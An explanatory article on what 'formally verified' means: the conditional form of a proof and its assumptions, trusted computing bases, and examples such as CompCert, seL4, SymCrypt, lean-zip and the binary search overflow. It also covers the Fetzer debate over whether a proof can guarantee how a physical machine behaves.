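# What "formally verified" warrants, and how the label is misread

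## What does it mean to say that a system is formally verified?

Engineers call a system formally verified when a computer has checked a proof that a mathematical model of the system meets a written specification, which states precisely what the system should do. The system may be a program, a processor or a communication protocol. Alan Turing wrote a proof about a program in 1949, and tools to support such proofs followed in the 1970s, but *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) dates the tools' wide practical use to much more recent years.

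The best-known verified system is probably seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code behaves as their specification describes. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C source code into processor instructions. Its proof shows that the translation preserves the source code's behaviour, and covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms by its developers' count. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs people or AI systems write in it. Lean FRO's *About* lists recent uses ranging from Microsoft's cryptographic code to a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem that the AI company Anthropic announced in September 2026.

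### The claim and its conditions

Results of this kind share one form, and it is a conditional:

*Checker K accepts a proof that, if assumptions A hold, model M satisfies specification S.*

The specification S is the written mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do. The model M is the mathematical description of the program, machine or protocol, and the proof is only about M. The assumptions A are everything the theorem takes as given, whether written down or built into the model. Some of them are axioms, which are statements a proof uses without proving them. K is the program that checks the proof. In a proof assistant, K is a small component called the kernel, which accepts or rejects each proof and is unrelated to operating-system kernels such as seL4.

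SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, is a current example. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of deployed and experimental SymCrypt code written in Rust. Their S is a transcription into Lean of the public standard for each algorithm, as close to the official text as they could make it. Their M is a Lean version of the Rust code, which the translation tools Charon and Aeneas generate. K is Lean's kernel. A contains conditions that any calling program must respect, along with axioms about processor instructions that the team copied from the manufacturers' manuals.

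One small theorem from that work is about a function that computes the remainder when a number x is divided by 3,329. The theorem is that if x is below 6,658, the function finishes without an error and returns the right remainder. The limit on x is a precondition and belongs to A. The guarantee about the result is a postcondition and belongs to S. For x = 7,000 the precondition is false, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the function still returns the correct answer, 342.

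AI agents wrote most of the proofs in the SymCrypt project. Nobody has to trust the agents to get the proofs right, because Lean's kernel checks every one. Ho and colleagues leave human reviewers to judge whether the specification is right, whether the properties are the right ones for this code, and which assumptions the results depend on.

A proof in this sense is a deductive argument about a formal model. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) conclude in *BP* that such a proof cannot by itself establish any property of the deployed system. Five further conditions must be true before the proof supports a conclusion about that system.

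1. A holds. In the example above, no calling program ever passes a number of 6,658 or more.
2. M matches reality. Charon and Aeneas translated the code faithfully, and the processor does what the axioms describe. The match need not be perfect, but it has to be good in every respect that bears on S.
3. S is what people want. Formal proofs, in the words of the seL4 project, "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".
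4. K is sound, which means that it never accepts a proof of something false. Faults of this kind, called soundness bugs, do occur.
5. The thing running is the thing modelled. seL4, for instance, exists in verified and unverified configurations under the same name, and its developers have found defects in the unverified ones.

These conditions overlap. A false assumption introduced by the model counts equally well as a failure of the first condition or the second.

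The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. John Rushby introduced the idea in 1981 for computer security. For verified software, Ringer and colleagues divide it into formal models (of a processor, say), components that have no formal model, and the tools that check the proof. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a branch of cryptography called zero-knowledge proofs, adds the theorem statement itself, because a kernel will accept a correct proof of a worthless theorem. For example, if the assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and the kernel will accept the proof.

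### A worked example: binary search

Binary search finds a target value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. Two variables, low and high, mark the first and last positions in that range. In each round the program computes a midpoint, mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down, and looks at the element there. If that element is smaller than the target, low becomes mid + 1. If it is larger, high becomes mid − 1. If it is equal, the search is over. If low passes high, the target is not in the list. A list of two billion elements takes at most 31 rounds.

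For this program, S requires that any position the program returns holds the target, and that the program reports the target missing only when it is not in the list. A includes the assumption that the list is sorted. M consists of the steps just described, with low, high and mid as whole numbers of any size.

The proof uses a loop invariant, a property that is true before the first round and that every round preserves. The invariant here is that every element before low is smaller than the target and every element after high is larger. It holds at the start because no elements lie before low or after high. Suppose it holds at the start of some round and the element at mid is smaller than the target. Since the list is sorted, everything before mid is smaller too, so low can move to mid + 1. The same reasoning applies to high when the element at mid is larger. If low passes high, the invariant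 implies that the target is not in the list. The search must end because each round removes at least one position. The proof requires mid to lie between low and high, which it always does because mid is the average of those two whole numbers, rounded down.

Jon Bentley published a proof of binary search along these lines in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known 1980s textbook, and then tested the program. Joshua Bloch wrote the same algorithm for Java's standard library, and reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that his version had been there for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

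The fault is in the midpoint calculation. Java stores these variables as 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. A sum above that limit wraps around, which in effect subtracts 4,294,967,296 from it. This happens, for example, in a search for a value near the end of a sorted list of two billion elements.

| Round | low | high | True sum | Sum in 32 bits | mid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
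| 1 | 0 | 1,999,999,999 | 1,999,999,999 | 1,999,999,999 | 999,999,999 |
| 2 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,999,999,999 | 2,999,999,999 | −1,294,967,297 | −647,483,648 |

In the second round, mid should be 1,499,999,999, but the program tries to read the element at position −647,483,648. Java stops with an error, and a C program would read some unrelated piece of memory, with unpredictable results. Bloch wrote that the code can fail on lists of 2<sup>30</sup> elements or more, but the shortest list on which his printed code can fail has 2<sup>30</sup> + 1 elements, or 1,073,741,825. His fix is to compute mid as low + (high − low) / 2, which equals (low + high) / 2 in ordinary arithmetic but never produces an intermediate result larger than high.

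Every step of the proof was correct, the list was sorted, and S was what programmers wanted. The second condition failed because M allowed whole numbers of any size, while the machine limited them. Python's integers can grow as large as needed, and Dasdan (2026), in *Binary Search Variants*, found that Python's standard library still computes its midpoint in the old way and gets correct results. The proof therefore supports a conclusion about the Python program that it does not support about the Java one, though both use the same line of arithmetic. The same gap can affect other programs. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, ran near-identical programs for the factorial of 30 in Haskell and OCaml. Haskell, with unbounded integers, returned 265,252,859,812,191,058,636,308,480,000,000, while OCaml returned 458,793,068,007,522,304.

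Whether a machine would have caught the mistake in Bentley's informal proof depends on the model it works with. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, treats integers as unbounded unless the programmer chooses otherwise, whereas compiled programs generally use fixed-width ones. Dafny's *The BoundedInts module* supplies special types to address this difference. When Dasdan gave Dafny the faulty midpoint, it reported only the failure of an added assertion that low + high stays within the 32-bit limit. An assertion that the midpoint itself stays within the limit would have passed, because the true average of two numbers below the limit is also below it.

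When M includes 32-bit arithmetic, the fault is found immediately. The documentation of SBV, a Haskell library that passes such questions to an automated solver, includes this midpoint calculation as an example. The solver finds a pair of values that cause an overflow, and it proves the repaired formula correct.

Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) classifies the error under wrong properties rather than under the model, because nobody had stated or proved that the sums would not overflow, but it concedes that a broken assumption is an equally good description. In a 1983 column, which *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* quotes, Bentley himself called his proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would rule out errors such as "word overflow".

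### Proofs and tests

Testing runs the actual system on some of its inputs, while a proof covers a model of the system on all of them. Even a trivial program can have too many inputs to test them all. One that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to try at a billion tests a second. One failed test is enough to prove that the program is wrong, but passing a test only shows that the program works in the case tried.

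The advantage of a test is that it runs the program on the real machine, with its actual compiler, processor and 32-bit integers. Searching for the last element of a list of 1.1 billion would have exposed the midpoint fault, whether or not the program had been proved correct. Bentley's tests missed it because lists of that size were not feasible in the 1980s. Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that "you have to test it too".

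The developers of seL4 run hundreds of tests on every change to the code. Some of these exercise hardware interfaces whose behavior the proof assumes, and some exercise unverified configurations. Others run on fully verified code to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended. The tests provide evidence on the second, third and fifth of the five conditions, on which the proof provides none.

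A proof about "all inputs" covers only the inputs of the program that was verified. In a March 2026 lecture, de Moura (2026, *Lean*) described how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and then proved the code correct: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The proof is about the Lean program, so it does not extend to computers running the original C library.

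### One word for many methods and properties

The word "verified" covers methods that differ a good deal in what they require of the programmer and in what serves as K. The most familiar is type checking, in which a compiler confirms that a program never confuses one kind of data with another. Computer Things gives the example of a function called inc, for "increment", whose declared type amounts to a small specification that the function takes an integer and returns an integer. The compiler checks this automatically, but it would also accept a version of inc that subtracts one instead of adding it.

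Static analysis tools examine a program's text without running it, usually to find particular classes of error, such as reads outside an array. Some are built never to miss an error in their class, and only those fit the conditional form. The rest can miss errors, so a clean report from one of them does not prove that the program is free of the errors it looks for.

Model checking explores every state that a simplified version of the system can reach. *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* likens it to exhaustive testing of the simplified version. If the search finds no bug, that is evidence that the original has none either, provided the simplification left out nothing relevant. If it finds one, an engineer still has to work out whether the bug is in the system or comes from the simplification.

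The more demanding methods require programmers to write specifications and loop invariants alongside the code. An automated solver then finds the proof, as in Dafny, or the programmers build it themselves in a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle (used for seL4) or Rocq (used for CompCert). Ringer and colleagues reserve the term "proof assistant" for tools whose proofs a small kernel can check, so they exclude Dafny. With Dafny, K is the whole verifier and its solver, which is much more software to trust than a small kernel.

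The properties vary as widely as the methods. For SPARK, a programming language for critical software, AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* sets out five levels:

- Stone: the code is valid SPARK.
- Bronze: variables have values before the program uses them, and data flows correctly.
- Silver: the program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero.
- Gold: certain key integrity properties hold.
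- Platinum: the program meets its full functional requirements.

The last of these corresponds to functional correctness, meaning that a program's behaviour always agrees with its full specification. A supplier could truthfully call a program formally verified after a proof at Silver level, which would show that the program never divides by zero but not that its answers are right.

For a single faithful model, the stronger property implies many of the weaker ones. seL4's functional correctness proof implies that its verified C code has no buffer overflows or null pointer dereferences, faults that static analysers look for one class at a time. This ranking does not hold across different models. Bentley aimed at functional correctness for binary search, the equivalent of Platinum, and missed an overflow that a Silver-level proof with 32-bit integers would have exposed.

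A proof of functional correctness also covers only what the specification covers. CompCert's theorem applies only when the compiler produces code without reporting an error, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. CompCert's definition of observable behaviour leaves out running time and memory use. That omission is harmless for most programs but matters in cryptography, because an attacker who measures how long a computation takes can sometimes work out the secret key. Ho and colleagues state that their proofs show that SymCrypt's results are correct, not that it resists leaks of this kind, which Microsoft looks for by testing the compiled code.

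## What has to be trusted without proof?

The trusted computing base of a proved program usually includes its compiler, its libraries and the operating system it runs on. The verification boundary is where the machine-checked proofs stop.

An engineer can list what must be trusted by following the program from source code to the instructions the processor executes and checking whether a theorem covers each step. The list also needs to include the kernel that checked the proof, the axioms and solvers the proof relied on, and the properties the team assumed instead of proving. According to *SoK*, the tools behind a proof are easier to under-report than the gaps in the system itself.

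### CompCert's inventory

CompCert exists largely to remove the compiler from other people's trusted bases, so its own trusted base matters to them too. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines that base in detail for the official releases and two extended versions. One of these, CompCert-KVX, adds optimisations and support for a Kalray processor.

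| Stage | What does the work | Bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé report |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the C source | Parser and type checker, partly proved; other steps unproved | Two, in rare cases |
| Meaning of C and of assembly language | Definitions that people wrote | A few subtle ones |
| Translation and optimisation | Proved code | None |
| Helper routines | Unproved OCaml code, reached through axioms | None |
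| Extraction to OCaml | Unproved extractor and OCaml compiler | None known to cause wrong output |
| Expanding and printing assembly | Unproved OCaml code | Most of the total |
| Assembling and linking | A separate toolchain, such as gcc | Not examined |

CompCert's front end turns C text into a tree-shaped data structure. Both front-end bugs were in elaboration, an unproved step that simplifies the tree and adds type information. In one of them, a test program declared an array t of three characters, then a second t of four characters inside a function, and on the same line an array s as large as t. The C standard gives s four characters, but CompCert gave it three. The theorem starts after elaboration, so it did not rule out this error. The later steps correctly translated the slightly altered program that elaboration produced.

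From that point on, the theorem connects a formal definition of what C programs do (the semantics of C) to a formal definition of what assembly programs do. Assembly language is the readable form of a processor's instructions. The official descriptions of C and of processors are in English, so people have to judge whether the formal definitions match them.

CompCert-KVX's formal definition of one instruction on Kalray's processor did not match the hardware. The instruction reads memory and returns 0 if the address is invalid, instead of halting the program. The definition also returned 0 for invalid addresses, but it counted any address outside the program's own blocks of memory as invalid. The processor checks only whole pages, so an address just past the end of a block may be readable and hold something other than 0. A developer could have written an optimisation that relied on the 0, proved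 it correct and still produced wrong code. The team corrected the definition so that the result in such cases is unknown.

Some of CompCert's routines are in OCaml, a conventional programming language, for speed. One of them is the register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's fast storage slots. Rocq, in which the developers wrote most of CompCert, knows these routines only through axioms that declare that a function of a certain type exists. Monniaux and Boulmé show how such axioms can go wrong:

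- If an axiom declares a natural number below zero, it contradicts arithmetic, and any statement at all becomes provable.
- If an axiom promises a result of at least 3 and the OCaml code returns 0, Rocq can prove that a check succeeds when in fact it fails.
- Rocq takes for granted that a function called twice with the same input gives the same answer. An OCaml routine that counts its calls does not, so a comparison of two calls is provably true and false when it runs.

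CompCert's developers limit the danger by never using axioms to describe what an outside routine does. The routine's answer serves as a suggestion that formally verified code can check. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs from this source.

They found none from extraction either. Rocq's extractor removes the proofs from Rocq code and translates the rest into OCaml, which the OCaml compiler turns into an executable program. Where OCaml's type system cannot express a Rocq type, the extractor inserts an instruction that switches off type checking, so an extractor fault could in principle corrupt memory. Finding none is only moderate evidence that the extractor is reliable, because CompCert may be the only major project that uses it, and few other users would have come across its faults.

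Most of the bugs were in the last step before the assembler. The proved part of CompCert ends with a list of instructions in memory. Unproved code then prints them as text and expands pseudo-instructions. A pseudo-instruction is a single entry, such as "copy this block of memory", that stands for several real instructions. CompCert-KVX printed the logical operation "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result, until a test with randomly generated programs exposed the error. CompCert itself printed some multiply-and-add instructions with their inputs in the wrong order. A faulty check in the memory-copying code produced wrong programs on four processor families, with no warning from the compiler, the assembler or the linker.

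Other faults in this step were harmless only by luck. The definitions of several pseudo-instructions omitted registers that the instructions overwrite, but CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. If a developer had added a common optimisation that kept important values there, every proof would still have succeeded, and the compiler would have produced wrong code.

An outside assembler and linker then turn the text into an executable program. Most programs also call libraries built with other compilers, and CompCert's theorem does not cover those calls. The hardware also has to behave as the definitions describe.

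### The lean-zip experiment

The zlib conversion that de Moura described in the March 2026 lecture is called lean-zip. Kim Morrison of Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, ran the project. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the program and its proofs "with minimal human guidance". *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that the work took about 660 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for any input under 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte).

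In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reported how a Claude agent tried to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Gopinathan also removed the parts that call the original C library, leaving only code written in Lean.

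The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against compression, decompression and the unpacking of several archive formats. It also wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 executions it found no memory faults in the code compiled from lean-zip's Lean source. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use to reserve memory and read files. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive parser.

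The memory fault comes from an integer overflow. The runtime stores an array of n bytes behind a 24-byte header, so it needs 24 + n bytes of memory. It computed that sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 2<sup>64</sup>, as Java's sum did at 32 bits in the binary search. If n is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the true sum is 2<sup>64</sup> + 23, but the computed sum is 23. The runtime reserved only that many bytes, too few even for the header, and then read up to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes from the file into the space after the header. The resulting buffer overflow overwrites memory outside the array, which attackers can sometimes exploit to take control of a program.

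A 156-byte ZIP file is enough to trigger the overflow. Each entry in a ZIP archive records its compressed size, and lean-zip's parser passed that number to the runtime without comparing it with the size of the file. The overflow requires one of the 24 largest numbers that fit in 64 bits. A smaller number that is still far too large, such as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), causes the other bug. The runtime tries to reserve that much memory and fails, and the program crashes. The standard unzip program checks the recorded size first and rejects such a file.

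Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which starts from data already in memory and covers only the decompression of data that lean-zip itself compressed. The archive parser had no theorems at all. Gopinathan nevertheless introduced the stripped-down program as "purely the verified code", which shows how easily people mistake which code is verified. The package's documentation did little to make this clear. The *lean-zip* page by kim-em (Morrison's user name) describes the package as Lean bindings for zlib and Zstandard, meaning code that lets Lean programs call those C libraries. Its examples use the function Zlib.compress, whereas the theorem is about ZlibEncode.compress.

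The clean result for the Lean code is also weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. The fuzzing tools detect crashes and memory faults, while the theorem is about getting the right data back. Lean's design prevents most memory faults, even in programs nobody has proved anything about. The unverified archive parser also had no memory faults of its own.

Some readers objected that the article's title unfairly blamed the proof. The title suggests that Lean accepted a false proof or that the proved functions gave a wrong answer, and neither happened. Nobody found data that was lost or altered by compression followed by decompression, and fixing the runtime did not require changing the theorem. Gopinathan answered that the whole running program is a fair target, because someone who loses money to a buffer overflow will not care which component contained it. Moreover, the parser was lean-zip's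 own code.

The objection is right about the theorem, and the article itself places both bugs outside the proofs. De Moura had written that a small kernel is what must be trusted, and that the AI, the automation and the human guidance are "outside the trust boundary". That is accurate for a reader who wants to believe the theorem. But the answer is right about the program, because a person who runs lean-zip must also trust Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler, and every part of the package that has no theorems.

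Lean's developers fixed the overflow within days. The release notes for version 4.29.1, dated 14 April (Lean, 2026), describe new checks on the arithmetic wherever the runtime reserves memory, so an impossible size now causes an out-of-memory error. Lean added the same fix to the older 4.28 series that day. These changes affect only the runtime, so the archive parser needs a separate check on the sizes it reads. The theorem has also changed. In a June presentation, Lean gave a version in which the caller chooses the size limit.

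### Why no two bases are alike

Projects that use the same proof assistant can have different trusted bases. SampCert, also written in Lean, generates the random noise that Amazon's cloud division adds to statistics to protect individuals' privacy. A purpose-built extractor produces the code that Amazon runs, so SampCert's trusted base includes that extractor and not Lean's compiler, according to Lean. SymCrypt's users instead trust Charon, Aeneas and a Rust compiler.

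*SoK*, published in July 2026, examines these differences for zero-knowledge virtual machines. Such a machine runs an ordinary program and produces a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. The machine relies on a set of polynomial equations that only a correct run should satisfy. If the equations are too weak, an attacker can prove false statements and, in some systems, create counterfeit money. Teams obtain a formal model of the equations in four main ways, and each adds something different to what must be trusted without proof.

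- A tool can extract the equations from the running code. The model then stays close to what runs, but the team must trust the tool. Extraction also discards the structure of the code, which makes the proofs longer and harder to reuse.
- A compiler can translate the code into a form that a proof tool accepts. More of the structure survives, and the translation pipeline joins the base. The translators available for Rust handle only part of the language and skip some of the fastest low-level code.
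- A person or an AI agent can write the model by hand. Testing then has to show that it matches the code. The team behind a model of the Jolt machine compared its tables with the Rust code on every input where the tables had at most 2<sup>16</sup> entries, and on random inputs elsewhere.
- Developers can write the equations in the proof assistant from the start. No separate model can then drift away from the code, but somebody has to rewrite existing systems, and the result may run more slowly.

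lean-zip took the last approach, and its users still had to trust the runtime. Everything below the level at which a team does its proofs stays in the base, however well the model matches the source.

The proof method also affects what must be trusted. An automated solver such as Dafny's is part of the trusted base unless it produces a certificate that a kernel can check. Even with a certificate, the team may have to trust the translation of the question into the solver's language. Some teams also assume a difficult property without proving it. The proofs for OpenVM, another zero-knowledge virtual machine, establish that its separate components have the right equations, but assume the cryptographic argument that connects them. *SoK* concludes that the trusted base is "not a fixed baseline", and finds no zero-knowledge virtual machine with an end-to-end proof.

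### What it costs to shrink the base

A project can avoid having to trust an ordinary compiler by switching to a verified one, provided the resulting code is fast enough. Monniaux and Six (2021) report in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* that developers adapted seL4 for CompCert and found the result too slow. CompCert optimises less than gcc because each optimisation needs a proof. CompCert's inlining step, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body, takes about 560 lines of code and about 2,100 lines of proof. Developers may have to repair those proofs when they change the compiler or adopt a new version of Rocq.

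In a statement quoted by Monniaux and Boulmé, seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, argued that, speed aside, CompCert would leave a gap in the chain of proof. seL4 and CompCert use different proof assistants, and nobody has shown that the two projects give C the same meaning. Heiser preferred to compile the kernel with gcc and then use translation validation, in which a separate tool tries to prove that the resulting binary matches the source. If gcc makes a mistake, the check should fail, so nobody has to trust gcc. But the developers must repeat the check whenever the binary changes, and a correct binary can fail it if the tool cannot handle gcc's transformations.

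Similar tools exist for the end of CompCert's own chain. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, also sells Valex, a program that compares the finished binary with CompCert's output for certain processors. CompCertELF, a research extension, adds a verified assembler for x86.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a different language, goes further by removing the need to trust an extractor or the OCaml compiler. Ringer and colleagues describe how its developers used it to compile itself, which produced a machine-code version of the compiler that is also covered by proof. Monniaux and Boulmé are not convinced that this is safer in practice. The OCaml compiler has far more users than a code generator built for a few verified projects, so its faults are more likely to have been found already. Generating machine code directly also requires an accurate definition of the processor's instructions, and CakeML's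 definition for one processor was wrong about how large a number an instruction could hold.

It takes less work to leave complicated code unproved and prove a simple checker for its results. Monniaux and Six did this for an optimisation that puts a copy of a loop's first iteration before the loop. Unproved OCaml code rearranges the program and supplies a map from each new instruction to the one it came from. A proved checker then compares the instructions pair by pair and rejects the new program if any pair doesn't match, so a mistake in the OCaml code can make the compiled program slower but can't make it incorrect.

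Developers can also avoid compilers by writing assembly and proving it correct. An engineer writing for zkSecurity, which researches zero-knowledge systems, has AI agents write assembly for RISC-V processors and prove it correct in Lean. The idea comes from a 2013 paper, but writing the proofs by hand had seemed too laborious. *SoK* cautions that this approach requires its own tools and specifications, so some of the trust shifts to those.

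AI is reducing the labour of proof faster than the other difficulties of producing verified software. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. It then describes a decompressor for the Zstandard format, written in Lean. Several AI models were asked to prove that the program built one of its central tables correctly, and they succeeded in about 20 minutes, after changing some of the code to make the proof easier. The decompressor was still ten times slower than the standard tool. The post also describes an attempt to replace slow Lean functions with fast assembly code and a proof that the two were equivalent. This worked only for tiny functions, and one small published example needed more memory than the author's computer had.

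Monniaux and Boulmé observe that researchers give a lot of attention to eliminating axioms and the extractor, where no CompCert bugs have turned up. They recommend instead systematic tests of the code that expands and prints instructions and, above all, a way to check CompCert's assembly definitions against the machines that run its output. Both measures target the stages where Monniaux and Boulmé found most of the bugs, though neither would shrink the trusted base.

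## What can a proof say about a physical machine?

Monniaux and Boulmé recommend comparing a processor's formal definition with real chips. This is a kind of testing, so it can't prove that the definition matches the chips. Two well-known papers, from 1979 and 1988, argued from such limits that program verification could never do what its supporters hoped.

### The argument of principle

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, retell it in their own terms, look for other proofs and use the result elsewhere. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs don't go through this process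 because they are long, shallow and dull, and nobody will ever read them, so people can only believe them blindly or not at all.

That part of the argument no longer holds, because a proof assistant's kernel now checks every step and people need to read only the definitions and the theorem. De Millo and colleagues considered automatic checking, but predicted that for any real-life program the message "will never read 'VERIFIED.'" That prediction was wrong, since both seL4 and CompCert have been verified.

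Two other points made by De Millo and colleagues have held up better. The first is that a program starts from an informal idea of what people want, and no proof can cover the step from that idea to a formal text, because the step is itself informal. The second is that a programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" knows that the program matches its specification, but not within what limits it will work or what happens beyond them, and may be tempted to leave out safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had made no provision for handling errors, on the grounds that "runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs". De Millo and colleagues wrote that bridge builders don't think this way, because nobody can "deduce logically that bridges stand".

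Some practitioners agreed. One with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that they could not recall a single case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful.

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The argument of Fetzer's *Program Verification* (1988) has four steps:

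1. An algorithm is an abstract object, so deduction can establish its properties with certainty.
2. A program running on a computer is part of a physical system of causes and effects.
3. People can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. So no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs.

Fetzer concluded that verification as a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance is not even a theoretical possibility". The main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field. The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* collects the disputed statements. In 1969 Hoare had called programming an exact science, because deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment". He also expected that proving the program, compiler and hardware correct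 would leave confidence in the results "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

### What the argument refutes

Ten verification researchers replied in the same journal with *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware, and said his argument would apply equally to most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer agreed that it would, but only where people misunderstand what such results establish.

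There is evidence both for and against the charge that Fetzer attacked a straw man. In a 1990 Usenet discussion, *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position*, the programmer Charlie Martin quoted a 1985 chapter by Donald Good, one of the ten. Good listed several reasons why a proved program might still misbehave, including faulty compilers and hardware, and wrote that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes". But Martin also reported that Hoare had said in print that a proved program no longer needs tests, which Martin called "folly". In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to the critics, McCarthy (1989) gave the goal of verification as "to eliminate testing the program on cases". So some researchers did hold the view Fetzer attacked, even if many were more careful. Fetzer replied to Martin that his article attacked Hoare's position and not the whole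 field, and that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics.

Much of the disagreement came from an ambiguity that the logician Jon Barwise identified. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) describes a "Fallacy of Identification", the mistake of treating a mathematical model as the thing it models. Hoare's sentence about "any given environment" can be read as making this mistake. Barwise had left those words out when he quoted the sentence, and when the mathematician Richard Dudley objected, Barwise replied that they have two meanings. If the environment is a physical machine, Fetzer is right and Hoare's claim is false. Hoare's claim can be true if the environment is an abstract model of a machine, but then it is only as useful as the model is accurate.

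All applied mathematics has this gap between a model and what it describes. In a letter Barwise quotes, Bevier, Smith and Young compared a physical AND gate with the logical function it computes. They argued that denying any relation between the two means denying that a mathematical model of anything can be useful. Barwise considered models of computers better than most, since people build computers and know how they work, but worried much more about models of a computer's users and surroundings.

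McCarthy's example of an airport landing program shows why. One specification is that the program clears an aircraft to land only after receiving a report that the previous one has left the runway. This relates the program's inputs to its outputs, so a proof can establish it from the program's text and the definition of its language. Another is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio links, the obedience of the pilots and the absence of aircraft that don't use the system. A proof of safe landing would need a mathematical theory of all of these, and would be no more reliable than that theory.

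Later critics have attacked Fetzer's wording. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, countered the claim that nobody can verify a running program by pointing out that every program meets a specification that is always true. The counterexample is valid, but such a proof has no practical value. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, proposed keeping the word "program" for the mathematical object and calling what runs "code". This makes the ambiguity harder to overlook, but somebody still has to show that the code corresponds to the program.

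Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle and was among those who wrote to the journal in 1989, returned to the subject in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He says Fetzer's argument is valid only against somebody who would abandon testing altogether, but he doesn't think testing closes the gap either. An experienced motorist can judge from a short drive how a car will handle on other roads, whereas Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode "if exactly 26 leaves happened to blow underneath it".

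Fetzer refuted the claim that a proof can, by itself, guarantee the behaviour of a machine. A proof can still support a prediction about the machine if there is evidence that the proof's assumptions are true. In Murray and van Oorschot's (2018) terms, a proof is deductive, while a claim about a deployed system is inductive because it rests on observation. An attack on the real system can show that the inductive claim was false, but it cannot refute a sound proof.

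On this view, a proof is valuable because it concentrates doubt on its assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, a leader of the seL4 proof, who wrote in 2009 that it took 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" and left evaluators free to examine the rest. Other methods also rest on assumptions. Anyone who relies on fuzzing to rule out memory faults assumes that the program in use will never reach a state the fuzzer missed, which is almost certainly false for any sizeable program. A proof's assumptions may well be true, and people can investigate them one at a time.

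Murray and van Oorschot examined a proof that the instructions of ARMv7, a family of processors, do not leak information between isolated programs. Arm's manual describes some results as "UNKNOWN", meaning that they can vary from moment to moment, but the formal model gave all of them the same fixed value. Murray and van Oorschot thought this was harmless for a theorem about leaks. However, the same model would almost certainly support a proof that some instruction always returns the same value for an UNKNOWN result, which readers shouldn't believe about a real chip. To notice the discrepancy, they would have to find it in about 7,000 lines of definitions.

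### What seL4's proofs assume

seL4's developers have done much of this searching for their users. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* has seven main entries.

| Entry | What the proofs take as given | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct | A mistake in those lines |
| Hardware | The hardware meets its specification, runs within its operating conditions and is free of tampering | A design fault, overheating, or a cosmic ray that changes a bit |
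| Cache and address-translation management | The kernel operates these parts of the processor correctly, so they don't affect its behaviour | A missing or wrongly applied maintenance operation |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a correct initial state | A wrong value at start-up |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition under which the kernel's own memory behaves normally | A condition they missed |
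| Direct memory access | No device misuses its ability to write to memory without going through the processor | A network card that overwrites the kernel |
| Side channels | The model includes every route by which information can leak | Any leak through timing |

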